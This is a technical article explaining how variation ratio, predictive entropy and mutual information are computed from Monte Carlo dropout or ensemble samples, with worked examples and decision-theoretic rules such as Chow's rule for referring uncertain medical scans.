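# Variation ratio, mutual information and predictive entropy as uncertainty signals from sampled predictions

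## Sampled predictions and the decisions they inform

The variation ratio, predictive entropy and mutual information are three measures of how uncertain a classifier is about a single input. All three are computed from several predictions for that input, which differ because each comes from a slightly altered copy of the model or from a new random draw. The variation ratio is one minus the share of predictions that fall in the most common class. Predictive entropy measures how evenly the average of the predictions spreads over the classes, and mutual information measures how much the separate predictions differ from one another. Engineers treat a high value as a warning that the prediction may be wrong, and the system can then hand the input to a person, decline to answer, or ask for a label.

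### One image, several predictions

A neural network that reads handwritten digits turns an image into ten scores, one per class, and a last step called softmax converts the scores into ten probabilities that sum to one. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) warned against taking the largest probability as the network's confidence. The probabilities come from a single setting of the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Other settings may fit the training data about as well, but they can give very different probabilities for images far from the training data.

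Gal and Ghahramani used a picture of the digit 1, rotated a little further in each of twelve images. The network classed the first five as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. The researchers then ran the network 100 times on each image, switching off a random part of it each time. For the first image, the score for class 1 was well above the others. For the images in the middle, the scores overlapped, and the softmax probability could be almost anything between 0 and 1. A single run would have hidden this variation, because it might have given 5 a high probability.

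Some notation will help from here on. Let T be the number of sampled predictions (samples, for short), C the number of classes, and $p_t(c)$ the probability of class c in sample t. The mean prediction is the average of the T vectors:

$$\bar p(c) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t(c)$$

Suppose a classifier looks for tumours in scans, and four samples put the probability of a tumour at 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6. The mean is 0.65. Four samples of 0.65 each would have the same mean, so a doctor who saw only the mean could not tell the two cases apart.

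### Where the samples come from

Dropout began as a training trick. At each training step it sets a random selection of the network's units to zero, which makes the network less prone to memorising its training data. For ordinary use engineers then switch every unit back on and rescale, so the same image always produces the same vector. Monte Carlo dropout leaves the random zeros on at prediction time. For one image it works like this:

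1. Draw a mask, a random string of zeros and ones with one entry for each unit in the layers that use dropout.
2. Switch off the units whose entry is zero, run the image through what remains, and store the softmax vector.
3. Repeat with a fresh mask until there are T vectors.
4. Average them to get the mean prediction, and keep the separate vectors too, because some of the measures need them.

Sampling predictions with dropout requires no change to training, so it works with any network that already uses dropout. It does require T runs per image instead of one. Gal (2016) points out in his doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, that a graphics processor can do these runs in parallel if the engineer fills a batch with T copies of the image.

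In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) trained several networks separately on the same data, each with different random starting weights and a different random ordering of the examples, and averaged their predicted probabilities. They recommend five networks by default. They also tried bagging, an older technique that trains each network on a random resample of the training set, but it worsened the results. Each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks usually do better with more data. Each sample in an ensemble is one network's softmax vector, so every extra sample requires a full training run.

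Separate training runs also vary in a different way from dropout masks. Networks that start from different random weights tend to reach quite different solutions, separated by regions of poor fit, while the masks all perturb one solution. In the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) attribute ensembles' better benchmark results to this difference. They call ensembles the de facto gold standard, but add that the lead narrows once engineers calibrate the individual networks properly. Language models can also supply samples, since they pick their words partly at random and can answer the same question many times.

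### The Bayesian reading of dropout and its critics

Why should random damage to a network reveal anything about what it has failed to learn? Gal and Ghahramani's answer comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian does not settle on one setting of the weights, but starts from a prior distribution over all settings and lets the training data turn it into a posterior distribution, which favours the settings that fit. The prediction is then an average over the posterior:

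$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, \omega)\, p(\omega \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\omega \;\approx\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y \mid x, \omega_t)$$

Here ω is the weights, $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data, and each $\omega_t$ is a draw from the posterior. Computing the posterior exactly is infeasible for a network of realistic size. Variational inference approximates it with a simpler distribution q, which it adjusts to minimize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between q and the posterior.

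Gal and Ghahramani chose a q whose samples are one fixed set of weights with the contributions of random units deleted. They argued that, with this q and a suitable prior, minimising the divergence amounts to minimising the usual objective for training with dropout and a penalty on large weights. If they are right, every network trained with dropout is an approximate Bayesian model, and each dropout mask yields one draw $\omega_t$.

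In *Variational Bayesian dropout*, Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), the last of whom co-authored the original paper, showed that the KL divergence between dropout's q and the true posterior is undefined, because q puts all of its probability on a thin set of weight settings to which the posterior gives none. They proposed a substitute objective and proved that the workarounds in the earlier papers were special cases of it. Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, went further and called the method "essentially non-Bayesian". They fitted a small model with ten weights to data from a function that the model could represent exactly. Switching each weight on or off allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 functions, and none of them was the true one, so dropout gave the truth a probability of zero. This is a harsh test, and a deep ensemble of five networks would also fail it,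 since it covers only five points in weight space. The result counts against calling dropout's samples a posterior, but it doesn't settle whether their spread is a useful warning.

How useful sampled predictions are for a decision depends on whether their spread responds to the data. *Counterfactual Prediction with Deep Instrumental Variables Networks* (2016) describes dropout's uncertainty as "effectively fixed in advance" by the dropout probability, which the engineer picks. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues similarly argued that any sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the training data. When the dropout rate isn't tuned on data, they found it more plausible to view dropout as an ensemble of networks with shared weights. Gal's thesis partly answers these objections by explaining that fixed randomness in the weights does not imply a fixed spread in the predictions, because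 later layers can stretch the noise for one input and shrink it for another. Gal also advises tuning the dropout rate on held-out data to get well-calibrated uncertainty.

Experiments also disagree about whether dropout's spread grows away from the training data. On a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide, Gal and Ghahramani found that the spread grew beyond the end of the data for one common type of unit (ReLU) and stayed bounded for another (tanh). In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) trained networks on points from a known wavy curve with a gap in the middle. Two Bayesian benchmark methods, a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network, became less certain inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but dropout's spread stayed nearly constant everywhere. When they pooled dropout networks trained from different random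 starts, the spread widened where data were missing, which favours ensembles. These were toy regression problems on networks with 32 units per hidden layer, against 1,024 in the carbon dioxide experiment, and the result may not carry over to large image classifiers.

*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, and *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) both still present dropout as an approximation to Bayesian inference, but warn that the dropout masks capture too little of the real posterior. Computing the three measures doesn't require the Bayesian interpretation. However, interpreting mutual information as the uncertainty that more training data would remove does require it, or at least requires samples whose spread behaves as if that interpretation were correct.

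### Two kinds of uncertainty, and how to score a warning

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcome. For example, a scan may be so blurred that expert readers would disagree about it no matter how many other scans they had studied. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model. Gal's example is a user uploading a picture of a cat to a website that identifies dog breeds from photographs.

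The lecture *Bayesian Neural Networks & Uncertainty* illustrates epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty with a one-dimensional classification example. Training examples between −6 and −4 all belong to one class, so there is no uncertainty there. There are no examples between −2 and 2, so the uncertainty there is epistemic. The two classes overlap between 3.5 and 4.5, so the uncertainty there is aleatoric, and more examples would not remove it. Ideally, predictive entropy is high in both the gap and the overlap, while mutual information is high only in the gap.

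The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is not entirely firm. Gal notes that a better instrument can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, and Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a modelling convention, since the same variation can count as either kind depending on the model and its input features.

Calibration, a standard criterion for judging uncertainty scores, is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated model gives each scan in a large set a tumour probability of 0.8, about 80% of them show a tumour. Calibration is distinct from accuracy. A classifier that is right 95% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.99 is accurate but badly calibrated.

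Selective prediction means answering only the inputs whose uncertainty is below a threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers. A system that answers 900 scans out of 1,000 and refers the rest has a coverage of 90%. Raising the threshold increases coverage and usually leads to more wrong answers.

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model receives in use and those in its training data, such as when a hospital's new scanner produces darker images than the old one. Out-of-distribution detection is the narrower task of flagging inputs that come from an entirely different source, such as Gal's cat.

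AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score ranks cases. If an uncertainty score has an AUROC of 0.9 for detecting errors, a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one nine times in ten. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't be used to choose a threshold.

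### One-pass decisions

A system makes a one-pass decision once per input, using one batch of samples and no retraining. Despite the name, the network may run many times, since the batch may hold a hundred samples.

A hospital system that accepts or refers scans typically draws T samples for each scan, computes one uncertainty score from them, and sends the scan to a radiologist if the score is above a threshold. Otherwise the automatic reading stands. Gal and Ghahramani describe the same arrangement for a post office that sorts letters by zip code and passes doubtful ones to a clerk. Gillis and Trappenberg observe that abstaining in this way and flagging unfamiliar inputs both amount to thresholding an uncertainty score. The purpose of flagging, however, is to detect images of the wrong kind, whether or not the system would classify them correctly. A team can also score 10,000 unlabelled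 images once and send the 500 with the highest scores to annotators. The annotation budget sets the cutoff in this case, so only the ranking of the scores matters.

Active learning, where much of the research on these measures developed, repeats its decisions in rounds. The model scores a pool of unlabelled examples, a person labels a few of the highest-ranked ones, and engineers retrain the model on the enlarged set before it scores the remaining pool. A poor choice in one round wastes some labels, but the next round starts from an updated model. A one-pass decision has no later round, so if a misread scan gets too low an uncertainty score, the system issues the wrong reading.

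Referral and active learning also have different aims. If a scan is too blurred for any expert to interpret, a referral system should flag it because the automatic reading is quite likely to be wrong. Labelling that scan would hardly improve the model, so an active learner should skip it. Good results in active learning therefore don't establish that a threshold on the same measure will identify the right cases to refer.

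### Where the three measures came from

All three measures are older than deep learning. Entropy comes from Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication. Freeman described the variation ratio in 1965 as a statistic for categorical data, which have no numerical average or variance. It is the share of cases that fall outside the most common category.

Mutual information reached machine learning through the design of experiments. *Bayesian Neural Networks & Uncertainty* traces the idea from Lindley to MacKay. Lindley proposed in 1956 to judge an experiment by how much it should reduce uncertainty about a model's parameters. Box and Hill used the idea in 1967 to choose between rival models in chemistry, and MacKay brought it to neural networks in 1992. Around the same time, "query by committee" trained several classifiers on the same labelled data and requested labels for the examples on which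 the classifiers disagreed. This method also read uncertainty from a spread of predictions, but used a committee instead of dropout masks to produce them.

Lindley's quantity was awkward to compute for a model with many parameters, because it required the uncertainty over all of them before and after each possible label. In 2011 Houlsby and colleagues made it practical with Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD). Mutual information is symmetric, so they could compute the same value from the uncertainty of the predicted class, which involves only C class probabilities per sample.

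In a 2016 thesis, Gal could summarise the T dropout runs by their variance for regression, but had to use other measures for classification. The thesis compares the variation ratio, predictive entropy and mutual information, all computed from the same kind of repeated runs.

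## The three measures computed from the same samples

The tumour scan with samples of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6 has the same mean prediction as a scan with four samples of 0.65. Predictive entropy and one version of the variation ratio depend only on the mean, so they give both scans the same score. Mutual information and another version of the variation ratio also depend on the individual samples, so they can give the scans different scores.

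### Predictive entropy

An outcome with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information when it happens: 1 bit if p is 1/2, 3 bits if p is 1/8. The entropy of a probability vector is the average of this quantity over the possible outcomes, and predictive entropy is the entropy of the mean prediction:

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} \bar p(c)\,\log_2 \bar p(c)$$

A class with probability zero adds nothing to the sum. Predictive entropy is zero when the mean prediction puts all the probability on one class, and highest, at log₂ C for C classes, when all classes are equally likely. The maximum is 1 bit for two classes, 1.58 for three and 3.32 for ten. For the tumour scan, a mean of 0.65 gives 0.93 bits, close to the two-class maximum.

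Many papers use the natural logarithm, which gives entropy in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so a threshold of 0.3 nats equals about 0.43 bits. An engineer who copies a threshold from a paper has to check which logarithm the paper used.

### Expected entropy and mutual information

Expected entropy reverses the order of the two operations. Instead of averaging the samples and taking the entropy of the result, it takes the entropy of each sample and averages those. The name comes from Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*. Mutual information is the difference between the two entropies:

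$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)$$

The entropies of the four tumour samples are 0.47, 0.72, 0.88 and 0.97 bits, which average 0.76. Mutual information is the predictive entropy minus this average, or 0.93 − 0.76 = 0.17 bits. If all four samples were 0.65, their average entropy would also be 0.93 bits, so mutual information would be zero.

The same quantity has a second form, which makes the role of disagreement easier to see. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, write predictive entropy as expected entropy plus the average KL divergence of the samples from their mean. Mutual information is that second term:

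$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_t(c)\,\log_2\frac{p_t(c)}{\bar p(c)}$$

We can get one form from the other if we replace the $\bar p(c)$ in front of the logarithm in the predictive entropy with the average of the $p_t(c)$ and collect terms. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are the same, so mutual information is zero when all the samples are identical and positive otherwise.

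Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, arrived at this formula from a question about the model's parameters. They wanted to label the input that would, on average, most reduce the entropy of the posterior:

$$H[\omega \mid \mathcal{D}] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H[\omega \mid \mathcal{D}, x, y]\big]$$

Computing this directly would take 100,000 posterior updates for a pool of 10,000 images with ten classes, and the entropy of the posterior isn't well defined for models with infinitely many parameters. Because mutual information is symmetric, we can swap the label and the parameters to get the difference of entropies above, using the samples to approximate the posterior.

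The swapped version also explains the name "disagreement". The score is high when the model as a whole is unsure of the label (high predictive entropy) but individual parameter settings are confident (low expected entropy), which can only happen if those settings are confident in different labels.

An older method, maximum entropy sampling, keeps the first term and drops the second. Houlsby and colleagues point out that this doesn't change the ranking in regression with the same amount of noise everywhere, because the second term is then constant. In classification, the second term varies from input to input. Without it, the score is predictive entropy, and an input on which every sample gives even odds can score as high as one on which confident samples disagree.

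### Three quantities under one name

"Variation ratio" is the least settled of the three terms. Freeman's statistic is calculated from counts of categories, but a neural network outputs probabilities, so researchers have to convert them into categories. They have done this in at least three ways, often citing the same sources.

Gal's thesis draws labels at random. After each run of the network, the procedure picks one class according to that run's softmax probabilities, so a class with probability 0.3 has a 30% chance of being the label. If the most common of the T labels comes up f times, then

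$$\text{sampled-label variation ratio} = 1 - \frac{f}{T}$$

Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, dispensed with the labels and used the mean prediction:

$$\text{mean-probability variation ratio} = 1 - \max_c \bar p(c)$$

The 2017 paper refers readers to the thesis for details without mentioning that the formula there is different. The mean-probability version is usually called *least confidence* in active learning, and *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (2025) calls it "sampled maximum probability".

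The third version counts votes. Each sample votes for its own most probable class, and the ratio is the share of votes that go to any class other than the winner:

$$\text{vote variation ratio} = 1 - \frac{1}{T}\max_c \#\{t : \arg\max_k p_t(k) = c\}$$

*The power of ensembles for active learning in image classification*, by Beluch, Genewein and colleagues, uses this version, which counts predicted class labels, but credits its measures to the 2017 paper. The active learning function *skactiveml.pool.variation_ratios* in scikit-activeml takes votes as its input and cites Beluch and colleagues. Going by the formulas, the "variation ratios" results in the 2017 paper and the ensemble paper are for different quantities.

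Gal's version and the mean-probability version converge to the same value as T grows. The chance that one run yields the label c is the probability of c averaged over all dropout masks. By the law of large numbers, the share of labels that are c and the mean prediction $\bar p(c)$ both converge to that average, so the largest share and the largest mean probability have the same limit. Gal makes this argument in a remark in the thesis. For finite T, sampling labels adds noise to a value that the probabilities already give directly. It also lowers the ratio on average, because the class drawn most often tends to have a share above its mean probability.

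The vote version has a different limit, which is one minus the share of all dropout masks that put the winning class on top. This limit doesn't depend on how far ahead the top class is. Suppose a hundred samples of a ten-class problem all give class 3 a probability of 0.11 and every other class slightly less than 0.1. Because all the samples share a top class, the vote ratio is zero, as it would be if they all gave class 3 a probability of 1. The mean-probability ratio is 0.89, close to its maximum of 0.9.

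The vote ratio can also be high when mutual information is close to zero. If half the samples give a tumour a probability of 0.51 and the other half give it 0.49, the vote ratio is 0.5, its maximum for two classes, but the mutual information is only 0.0003 bits because the samples hardly differ. The vote ratio is therefore a poor stand-in for mutual information too. Both depend on disagreement, but mutual information depends on how far apart the samples are, whereas a vote changes only when a sample crosses the line between two classes.

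The majority vote can also differ from the top class of the mean prediction, which matters if the system answers with the latter. Suppose three samples give a tumour a probability of 0.55 and two give it 0.1. The majority votes for a tumour, but the mean is 0.37, so the system reports no tumour. The vote ratio of 0.4 is the share of samples that disagree with the majority, whose answer the system didn't give. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Characterizing Adversarial Defects of Deep Learning Software*, avoided a similar mismatch by measuring the share of dropout samples whose top class differed from the prediction of the original network, with dropout off. If every dropout sample votes for a tumour and the original network reports none, the ordinary vote ratio is 0 and their variant is 1.

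The variation ratio is also coarse. With five networks, it can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, so ranking 10,000 images by it gives at most five levels, and another criterion has to break the ties.

### Two inputs worked by hand

A small example with T = 4 samples and C = 3 classes shows how the measures differ. For input A, all four samples are identical, and none clearly favours one class. For input B, each sample is confident, but two favour class 1 and two favour class 2.

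| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | four of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | two of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), two of (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) |
| Mean prediction | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | (0.475, 0.475, 0.05) |
| Vote variation ratio | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mean-probability variation ratio | 0.5 | 0.525 |
| Predictive entropy (bits) | 1.36 | 1.24 |
| Expected entropy (bits) | 1.36 | 0.57 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0 | 0.67 |

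For A, the three classes contribute 0.50, 0.53 and 0.33 bits to the predictive entropy. For B, classes 1 and 2 contribute 0.51 bits each and class 3 contributes 0.22. A has the higher entropy because its third class has a probability of 0.1, compared with 0.05 for B's. B is more uncertain by every other measure of overall uncertainty or disagreement in the table.

Which input is referred can therefore depend on the measure. A cutoff of 1.3 bits on predictive entropy refers A and accepts B, and a cutoff of 0.3 bits on mutual information does the reverse. A cutoff of 0.4 on the mean-probability ratio refers both. If the mean predictions are well calibrated, an automatic answer would be wrong about half the time for either input, so a hospital would presumably want both referred, but it would miss A if it used votes or mutual information.

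The table omits the sampled-label ratio because the samples don't determine it. Four random labels drawn for A could all match, giving a ratio of 0, or split two and two, giving 0.5. The average over all possible draws is about 0.35, below the 0.5 that the ratio approaches with many samples.

We can also use input B to check that Houlsby and colleagues' swap works. Suppose one of the four samples comes from the right model, and each is equally likely to be that one. The samples split evenly between class 1 and class 2, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about which group contains the right model. Now suppose an expert labels the input.

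1. With probability 0.475 the label is class 1. The first camp gave this label a probability of 0.9 and the second gave it 0.05, so the first camp is now right with probability 0.9/0.95, or about 0.947. The remaining uncertainty is 0.30 bits.
2. With probability 0.475 the label is class 2, and the same calculation leaves 0.30 bits.
3. With probability 0.05 the label is class 3. Both camps thought it equally unlikely, so the label doesn't help, and the full 1 bit remains.

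The average remaining uncertainty is 0.33 bits, so learning the label reduces uncertainty by 0.67 bits on average. This matches the value in the table, which was computed from the entropies of the predictions. For A, the reduction is zero because the four samples are identical and no label could favour one over another.

The mean-probability ratio can be split in a similar way to entropy. Hofman and colleagues, who derive the split from the zero-one loss, subtract the average of $1 - \max_c p_t(c)$ over the separate samples and treat the rest as epistemic. For A, this average is the whole 0.5, so the epistemic part is zero. For B, the average is 0.1, because each sample gives its top class a probability of 0.9, and the remaining 0.425 of the 0.525 comes from disagreement between samples. The epistemic part, like the vote ratio, is zero whenever all samples have the same top class, but it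 gives more weight to a dissenting sample when that sample's probability for its own top class is well above its probability for the others' choice.

### Gal's dogs and cats

In the thesis, Gal explains the measures with three cases for a classifier that separates dogs from cats. In the first, every sample gives "dog" a probability of 1. In the second, every sample gives it 0.5. In the third, half the samples give it 1 and the other half give it 0.

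All the measures are zero in the first case. The second and third cases have the same mean prediction, (0.5, 0.5), so predictive entropy and the mean-probability ratio are at their maximum in both. Mutual information is zero in the second case, where every sample gives even odds, and at its maximum in the third, where half the samples confidently predict one class and half the other. Gal describes the second case as one in which the prediction is uncertain but the model is confident about its output.

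The thesis gives 0.5 for all three measures in the third case, and for the variation ratio and predictive entropy in the second. That value is correct only for the variation ratio. The entropy of (0.5, 0.5) is 1 bit (0.69 nats), and so is the mutual information in the third case. Gal's qualitative point still holds, but the error could mislead anyone choosing a threshold, because an entropy of 0.5 bits corresponds to predicted probabilities of about 0.89 and 0.11, not 0.5 each.

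The second case also depends on which variation ratio is used. With Gal's random labels, the ratio approaches 0.5 as T grows. With votes, every sample is a tie, so the result depends on how the software breaks ties. Typical code always picks the first class, so all the votes are identical and the ratio is zero. If each sample instead gives "dog" a probability of 0.501, there are no ties and the ratio is again zero. So the vote ratio agrees with mutual information on the input that Gal used to contrast the variation ratio with mutual information.

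### How far the measures can part

With two classes, predictive entropy and the mean-probability ratio always order inputs in the same way. If r is the ratio, the two mean probabilities are r and 1 − r, and the entropy is

$$h(r) = -r\log_2 r - (1-r)\log_2(1-r)$$

This function rises steadily from 0 at r = 0 to 1 bit at r = 0.5, the highest r possible with two classes. Every threshold on one measure therefore has an exact equivalent on the other. For example, a ratio of 0.2 corresponds to 0.72 bits. The two measures have the same AUROC and select the same scans for referral at any given coverage. If a two-class experiment finds a difference between entropy and "variation ratio", it must have used one of the other versions of the ratio, or different samples for each measure.

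With more classes the link loosens, because the ratio depends only on the top class while entropy also depends on how the rest of the probability is spread. Suppose the top class has a mean probability of 0.7 and there are ten classes. Entropy is lowest if a single rival has the remaining 0.3, which gives h(0.3) = 0.88 bits. It is highest if the nine rivals share the 0.3 equally. For r up to 0.5, the general limits are

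$$h(r) \;\le\; H(\bar p) \;\le\; h(r) + r\log_2(C-1)$$

The upper limit comes from Fano's inequality, which *A New Approach of Deriving Bounds between Entropy and Error* (2013) gives as a relation between entropy and the probability of error. Here the limit is 0.88 + 0.3 × 3.17 = 1.83 bits. With 1,000 classes and the same top probability, it would be 3.87 bits.

The range is wide enough that the two measures can rank two inputs in opposite orders. A mean prediction of 0.7 for one class, with the rest spread evenly over nine others, has an entropy of 1.83 bits. A mean prediction split evenly between two classes has an entropy of only 1 bit, although its top class is much less likely to be right. A system that refers the highest-entropy inputs to a person would refer the first input before the second.

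Mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy, because it equals predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the sampled predictions, which can't be negative. Smith and Gal point out that low predictive entropy therefore guarantees low mutual information, and that high mutual information guarantees predictive entropy at least as high. With the same cutoff in bits for both measures, predictive entropy will flag every input that mutual information flags, and usually others as well. An attacker can exploit this bound by altering an image to make the network confident in a wrong class, which lowers predictive entropy and therefore limits how high mutual information can be.

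Predictive entropy and mutual information are equal when every sample puts all its probability on one class, because expected entropy is then zero. The three versions of the variation ratio are also equal in this case, since a sample's random label, its vote and its probability vector all indicate the same class. The versions can differ more as individual samples spread their probability over more than one class.

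Mutual information also can't exceed log₂ T, the number of bits needed to identify one of the T samples, because a label can reveal at most which sample was right. For an ensemble of five networks, the limit is 2.32 bits, while entropy can reach 3.32 bits on a ten-class problem.

### Mutual information and variance

Some researchers skip the logarithms and use the variance of the sampled probabilities, averaged over the classes. To see why this rather ad hoc score works as well as it does, Smith and Gal replaced log p in the formula for mutual information with the first term of its series, p − 1, and got the sum of the variances of the class probabilities. Variance therefore roughly approximates mutual information, up to a constant. The approximation is rough because log p is close to p − 1 only when p is close to 1, and most of the probabilities in a prediction are not close to 1.

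Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, obtained a better approximation by expanding the entropy itself around the mean prediction. The first-order terms vanish, because the samples' deviations from their mean cancel out. The second derivative of the entropy with respect to p(c) is −1/p(c), and there are no terms that mix classes. So for samples close to their mean,

$$I \;\approx\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{\operatorname{Var}[p(c)]}{\bar p(c)}$$

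in nats. For a two-class input with half its samples at 0.65 and half at 0.75, the formula gives 0.00595 nats, or 0.0086 bits, and the exact mutual information is also 0.0086 bits.

Smith and Gal's version gives every class the same weight, whereas this one gives more weight to classes with a low mean probability. For example, a scan whose tumour probability moves between 0.49 and 0.51 has the same variance as one whose tumour probability moves between 0 and 0.02, but the mutual information is 0.0003 bits for the first and 0.01 bits for the second. An unweighted variance would rank the two scans equally, although only some of the second scan's samples give a tumour zero probability.

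Toure and Stephens developed the formula to give each class its own term in the sum, so a clinic can see whether the samples disagree about a harmless condition or a dangerous one. Raw variance is a poor guide here because a class with a mean probability of 0.01 can't have a variance above about 0.01, however sharply the samples disagree about it. Dividing by the mean corrects for that limit.

The same division makes the approximation unreliable for rare classes. Suppose one sample in ten gives a rare disease a probability of 0.5 and the other nine give it zero. The formula puts the disease's contribution at 0.225 nats, about twice the exact value of 0.115. To catch such cases, Toure and Stephens compute the ratio of the expansion's next term, which depends on how skewed the samples are, to the term they kept. They treat a ratio above 0.3 as a warning, and in this example it is about 2.7.

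The check can miss errors when the samples are far apart but symmetrical. For input B, the ratio is zero for both classes on which the samples disagree, yet the approximate formula gives 0.55 bits (averaging the squared deviations over the four samples), while the exact value is 0.67. The exact formula uses the same samples and takes hardly any more computing, so a system that needs only the total has little reason to use the approximation. The breakdown by class doesn't require it either. Toure and Stephens note that mutual information also divides exactly into one term per class, although those terms, like variance, shrink towards zero for very rare classes.

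## Theory of which measure each decision needs

Predictive entropy and mutual information ranked inputs A and B in opposite orders for referral. Decision theory can resolve such conflicts if someone first specifies the loss from an error and the loss from a referral.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs a hospital 10, a referral costs 1 and a right answer costs nothing. If the system answers, its best choice is the most probable class, and its chance of being wrong is one minus that class's probability. Call this chance r. Answering then costs 10r on average and referring costs 1, so the system should refer whenever r is above 0.1. For any pair of costs, it should refer if

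$$1-\max_c \bar p(c) \;>\; \frac{\text{cost of a referral}}{\text{cost of an error}}$$

Chow published this rule in 1970. The left-hand side is the mean-probability variation ratio. The tumour scan with a mean prediction of 0.65 has a ratio of 0.35, so answering would cost 3.5 and the system refers it. Answering would cost 5 for input A and 5.25 for input B, so it refers both too. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which the referral cost varies by input. A hospital could use it to refer more readily when a radiologist is on duty.

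Nothing else in the samples can improve this decision. If sample t has the right probabilities, an answer ĉ is wrong with probability $1 - p_t(\hat c)$, and the average of these chances over the samples is $1 - \bar p(\hat c)$. For the tumour scan, the four chances are 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4, which average 0.35. Four samples that all gave ĉ a probability of 0.65 would have the same average without any disagreement. The disagreement would matter if the system could act on it, for instance by collecting labels and retraining, but a one-pass decision doesn't allow that. The rule assumes that the mean prediction is correct, so an overconfident model will let through more errors than the costs justify.

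With two classes, predictive entropy leads to the same decisions as the variation ratio. With more classes, the two measures can rank two inputs in opposite orders. If the loss function then sets a threshold between the inputs' variation ratios, no entropy threshold gives the right decision for both.

### Targets instead of prices

Many hospitals couldn't weigh a referral against a misread scan in the same units, so they might find it easier to set a maximum error rate for the scans that the system answers, or a minimum coverage. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that both versions have the same kind of solution as Chow's. The system accepts inputs when the expected loss of its answer is below a threshold, and only the method of finding that threshold differs.

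When a system has to meet a target error rate, the threshold on each scan's error chance can be well above the target. Suppose 900 of 1,000 scans have an error chance of 0.02 and the other 100 have an error chance of 0.2. If the hospital tolerates errors in 5% of the answered scans, the system can answer all 1,000, because it expects only 18 + 20 = 38 errors. If the hospital tolerates 3%, the system can answer the 900 safer scans and 52 of the riskier ones. All 100 riskier scans have the same error chance, so the system can pick the 52 at random, and the optimal rule includes a random choice for such ties.

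Any score that ranks inputs by their expected loss is good enough for this purpose, and Franc and colleagues call such a score a proper uncertainty score. Mutual information and the vote variation ratio don't qualify, since both are zero for input A, where the automatic answer is wrong half the time.

### Unequal error costs

Chow's threshold on the ratio relies on all errors having the same loss. Suppose instead that the loss is 100 for a missed tumour, 10 for a false alarm and still 1 for a referral. If p is the probability of a tumour, the expected loss is 100p for answering "no tumour" and 10(1 − p) for answering "tumour". The system should therefore answer "no tumour" only if p is below 0.01, answer "tumour" only if p is above 0.9, and refer every case in between.

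*What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (Hu, 2011) derives the general rule for two classes. Each answer has its own threshold, equal to the referral cost divided by the cost of giving that answer wrongly. Chow's single threshold is the special case in which the two error costs are equal. Referral is never worthwhile above a certain cost, which is 100 × 10/(100 + 10), or about 9.1, when the error costs are 100 and 10. The paper also allows the referral cost to depend on the true class, which would suit a hospital where the delay harms patients with tumours more than patients without.

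Under these costs, a scan with a tumour probability of 0.05 and one with 0.95 need different decisions. For the first, "no tumour" is the answer with the lower expected cost, but that cost is still 5, so the system should refer the scan. For the second, "tumour" has an expected cost of only 0.5, so the system should give that answer. Both scans have a mean-probability ratio of 0.05 and a predictive entropy of 0.29 bits, so neither measure can distinguish them. Mutual information also treats the classes alike, so it can't distinguish them either if their samples mirror each other.

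The remedy is to threshold the expected cost of the cheapest answer:

$$\min_k \sum_{c=1}^{C} \bar p(c)\,\text{cost}(\text{answer } k \text{ when the truth is } c) \;>\; \text{cost of a referral}$$

This is still one threshold on one number, which depends only on the mean prediction. A team whose errors differ in severity therefore needs a loss table, but it has no more use for the disagreement among samples than a team whose errors are equally serious.

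### From a loss to a measure

Chow's rule derives its uncertainty measure from a loss. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues more generally that once someone specifies a loss, the right uncertainty measure is the loss they expect from their best action. If they forecast a number and the loss is squared error, the best forecast is the mean of their beliefs and the expected loss is the variance. If they announce a probability vector q and the loss is −log₂ q(y) when class y occurs, the best announcement is their actual beliefs and the expected loss is the entropy.

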